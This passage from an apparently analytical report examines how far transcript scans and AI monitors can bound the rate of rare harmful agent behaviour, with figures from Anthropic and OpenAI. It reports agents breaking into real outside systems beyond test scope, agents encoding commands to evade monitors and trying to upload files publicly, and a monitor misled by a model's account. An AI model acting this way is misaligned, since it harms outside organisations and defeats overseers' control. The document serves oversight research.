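Long transcripts make low false-positive rates harder to reach. The runs that Anthropic analysed most closely in the July incidents had between about 1,300 and 2,100 actions each. A judge that scores each action separately, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 per action, would flag about 2% of harmless runs with 2,000 actions. The judge could read the whole transcript at once, but Dubois and colleagues warn that models often struggle with long inputs and miss material in the middle. They suggest splitting long transcripts into smaller pieces, but this again gives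 the judge more than one chance to raise a false alarm. Reading only the beginning would have missed the incident in one of the runs, where the model spent its first 1,800 or so actions on the intended target and reached a real company's system only in the last eighth of the transcript.

A detector can easily reach high recall by accepting many false alarms. Anthropic tested the classifiers that block hacking requests in some of its released models on the three July incidents, and the classifiers would have blocked all three. But they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each transcript, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They also flagged many actions from before the models had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

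The September assessment doesn't give the wider scan's recall or false-positive rate, or the number of transcripts Claude flagged. The four confirmed incidents stand without these figures, but readers need them to assess the claim that there were no others.

### What finding nothing proves

Suppose a share $\pi$ of transcripts is harmful and a search finds a share $r$ of the harmful ones. Each transcript then has a chance $r\pi$ of producing a find. If transcripts are independent, the chance that $N$ of them produce none is

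$$(1-r\pi)^N \approx e^{-r\pi N}$$

When this chance is below 5%, a search that finds nothing is evidence against a prevalence that high. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 5%, the 95% upper limit is

$$\pi \le \frac{3}{rN}$$

For a perfect search, statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand transcripts with no finds put the prevalence below 0.3%.

Anthropic's wider scan found no break-ins more severe than the four known incidents. The table shows what finding none would prove at different levels of recall.

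| Recall | Upper limit on prevalence | Most that the scan could have missed in this log |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 160 million | 0 |
| 90% | 1 in 145 million | 1 |
| 50% | 1 in 80 million | 4 |
| 10% | 1 in 16 million | 28 |
| 1% | 1 in 1.6 million | 298 |

The last column gives the largest number of harmful transcripts that a scan would miss entirely at least 5% of the time. The chance of missing all $H$ harmful transcripts is $(1-r)^H$. If a perfect scan finds no harmful transcripts, the log contains none. But the same models and tests could still produce one in the next 481 million transcripts, and the limit on prevalence applies to that risk.

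The upper limit is higher for break-ins as severe as the known ones, because the scan found four of them rather than none. If each incident counts once, the 3 in the formula becomes about 9.2, the highest average at which four or fewer incidents would still occur at least 5% of the time.

Repeated runs of the same task weaken the limit, as they did for reference sets. If the 481 million transcripts came from a million different tasks, and the harm depended mainly on the task, the scan would effectively have tested a million cases. A perfect scan that found nothing would then limit the share of harmful tasks to 3 in a million, about 480 times weaker than the limit if every transcript counted as a separate case. The incidents suggest that tasks matter, since four of the seven runs were attempts at the same test.

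### When nobody has measured the recall

If nothing is known about the recall $r$, finding no events sets no upper limit on their rate, because $r$ could be zero. Recall is nearly zero for some harms. Anthropic's filter looked for signs of internet access, so transcripts of a model sabotaging files inside its own test environment would usually not have reached Claude for review.

The scan again found all four known incidents of the harms it was meant to find, which is a small test of its recall. A scan with a recall of 47% would find all four only 5% of the time, so recall was probably higher. Putting 47% into the formula gives a limit of about one in 76 million for more severe break-ins. Each of the two steps could be wrong 5% of the time, so by Bonferroni the limit holds with at least 90% confidence. Counting seven runs instead of four incidents would raise the lower limit on recall to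 65%, but runs that attempt the same test are not independent.

This calculation assumes that hidden incidents are as easy to find as known ones, but they may well be harder. Anthropic knew what the four known incidents looked like before it ran the wider scan. AI searches had also already found those four, and AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In the PyPI incident, an Anthropic monitor accepted the model's mistaken account of its surroundings and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was hidden from it.

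The recall of a whole search is the product of the recall at every step, including human review. If a filter keeps 95% of real incidents, a judge flags 90% of those, and reviewers confirm 95% of those flagged, the search finds 81%. During a freeze in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring rules that a model could cheat. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Reviewers would probably make this mistake more often when harms are rare, because someone who has just read a thousand false flags may expect the next to be false too.

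Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is a weak check in a log of one million and an even weaker one at this scale. If people read 1,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the filter discarded and found nothing, there could still be up to 1.4 million harmful ones among the rest, by the rule of three. Anthropic would learn much more from the same effort by planting incidents. If the scan found all of 100 realistic ones, its recall for incidents of that kind would be at least 97%, by the same rule.

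METR may be able to provide a better check. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The investigation was initially to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR's separate October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's August risk report, so it wasn't an independent search of the transcripts.

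### Transcripts that nobody searched

The search missed the fourth incident in July because it didn't include that incident's transcript, so a better judge would not have found it. Recall measured on the searched transcripts doesn't count such misses.

If a share $u$ of all transcripts is unsearched, the worst case is that every one of them is harmful. The upper limit on prevalence across the whole log is then

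$$(1-u)\,\frac{3}{rN}+u$$

Suppose the July review had looked for some other harm with perfect recall and found none. The upper limit on the harm's rate in the 141,006 runs would have been one in 47,000. Suppose also that the missed batch made up 5% of all the relevant runs (an invented figure, since Anthropic hasn't published the batch's size). In the worst case, where every missed run contained the harm, the limit for all the runs would have been just over 5%, more than 2,000 times higher. That isn't a realistic estimate, but justifying a lower limit requires a reason to think that the missing transcripts resemble the others, and batches often go missing because someone stored or labelled them differently.

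The wider scan also had gaps. It covered many of Anthropic's tests outside cybersecurity, but not necessarily all of them, and the published description doesn't mention customers' conversations. Other organisations also test Claude on their own systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of them (21%), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, compared with one in 69 million in Anthropic's scan. The two counts use different standards of severity and come from quite different conditions, so a limit from one log can't be applied to another.

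### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. By then the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. The roughly 1,000 moderate alerts mentioned earlier came from tens of millions of runs over five months, and no run triggered an alert at the top level.

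The monitor did find real misbehaviour. Some agents had encoded their commands to get round other monitors, and some had tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had seen no real cases of sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of the model's own) or sandbagging (deliberately doing poor work).

Unlike Anthropic's figures, these give an upper limit on the false-positive rate. "Tens of millions" of runs means at least 10 million, so at most about one run in 10,000 triggered a moderate alert. Even if all those alerts were false, the false-positive rate at that level would be no higher than about one in 10,000, whatever the monitor's recall.

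For harm at the top level, 10 million runs with no alerts give an upper limit on the rate of 3 in 10 million if the monitor's recall is perfect, and 6 in 10 million if it is 50%. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own. This is some evidence of good recall, but only for behaviour that an employee would notice. If an agent successfully hid its actions, they would appear in neither the alerts nor the employee reports. The count of zero also depends on how the monitor grades severity. A person would still have read the transcript if the monitor had rated a very serious act as moderate, but probably not if it had rated the act as minor.

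OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, which is unusually good coverage. The rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups, which are a plausible place for unusual behaviour. If traffic is roughly proportional to runs, 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000 unmonitored runs. In the worst case, this raises the limit for all of OpenAI's internal coding work to 0.1%, over 3,000 times the limit for the monitored runs. Monitoring the remaining runs would therefore strengthen the guarantee more than any improvement to the judge.

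### How these scans compare with published advice

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how the institute studied 6,390 of its own transcripts to find faults such as refusals and broken tools, as well as typical ways that models fail. In April 2026, Dubois and colleagues, from AISI, METR and several other organisations, published a guide that sets out seven steps for analysing transcripts. Most of Anthropic's search fits these steps fairly well.

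| Step in the guide | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Define the purpose | Looked for runs that had broken into real outside systems |
| Prepare a database of logs | Left out a batch in July, then gathered 481 million transcripts |
| Explore the logs | Used AI agents for the July search |
| Refine the question into signals | Chose signs of internet access |
| Develop a scanner | Combined a filter with a review by Claude |
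| Validate the scanner | Found the four known incidents again, but published no error rates |
| Use the results | Notified the affected organisations and added monitoring |

The batch was missed because of a failure in preparing the database. A simple count can help at this step. In a worked example using 1,247 attempts at cybersecurity puzzles, Dubois and colleagues checked that every combination of model and test had the same number of runs. A developer could similarly compare the number of transcripts in a search with the number of runs its systems had started.

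They also removed incomplete runs, which makes sense when measuring how often models refuse a task but would be risky in a search for incidents. One of Anthropic's four incidents ended when the session timed out, and another when the model used up its token allowance. A filter for completed runs could delete the transcripts of such incidents, depending on how the log labels them.

For rare behaviour, the guide recommends running a broad scanner first and then having people review what it flags. For example, it suggests flagging all internet use to find agents that cheat by searching the web. Anthropic's filter worked similarly, but it flagged so many transcripts that a model had to review them next.

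Validation is the hardest step to scale up. Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal scanner on 400 samples, and it scored 0.998 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. That is excellent for their purpose, but even if all 400 samples had been free of refusals and the scanner had flagged none, the rule of three would only put its false-positive rate below 0.75%. At that rate, a review of 9.2 million transcripts could produce 69,000 false flags. Dubois and colleagues had aimed to label about a quarter of their dataset, and the same share of Anthropic's transcripts would be 120 million. They list the right size for a validation set as an open question.

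The guide also says that, when a scanner reports only its detections, people should check some of the transcripts it didn't flag, ideally without knowing whether the scanner flagged them. People who review only flagged transcripts always know, but a developer could plant incidents in their queue and count how many they dismiss. OpenAI already has some of the data for a similar measurement, because many of its 1,000 moderate alerts came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. If it also counted the tests that raised no alert, it could estimate recall, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour its staff thought to try.

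Dubois and colleagues recommend that researchers compare a rate with a suitable baseline, which can be informative even when the rate itself is doubtful. Anthropic used classifiers to look for training runs in which a model justified a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that a website was simulated. In one group of computer tasks, the classifiers flagged 0.65% of runs early in the training of Claude Mythos 5 and 0.14% late in training. For the later Mythos 5.1, they flagged 0.022%. If the false-positive rate was 0.02% throughout, the true rates for Mythos 5 would still be about 0.63% and 0.12%, but nearly all the cases in Mythos 5.1 would be false. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates.
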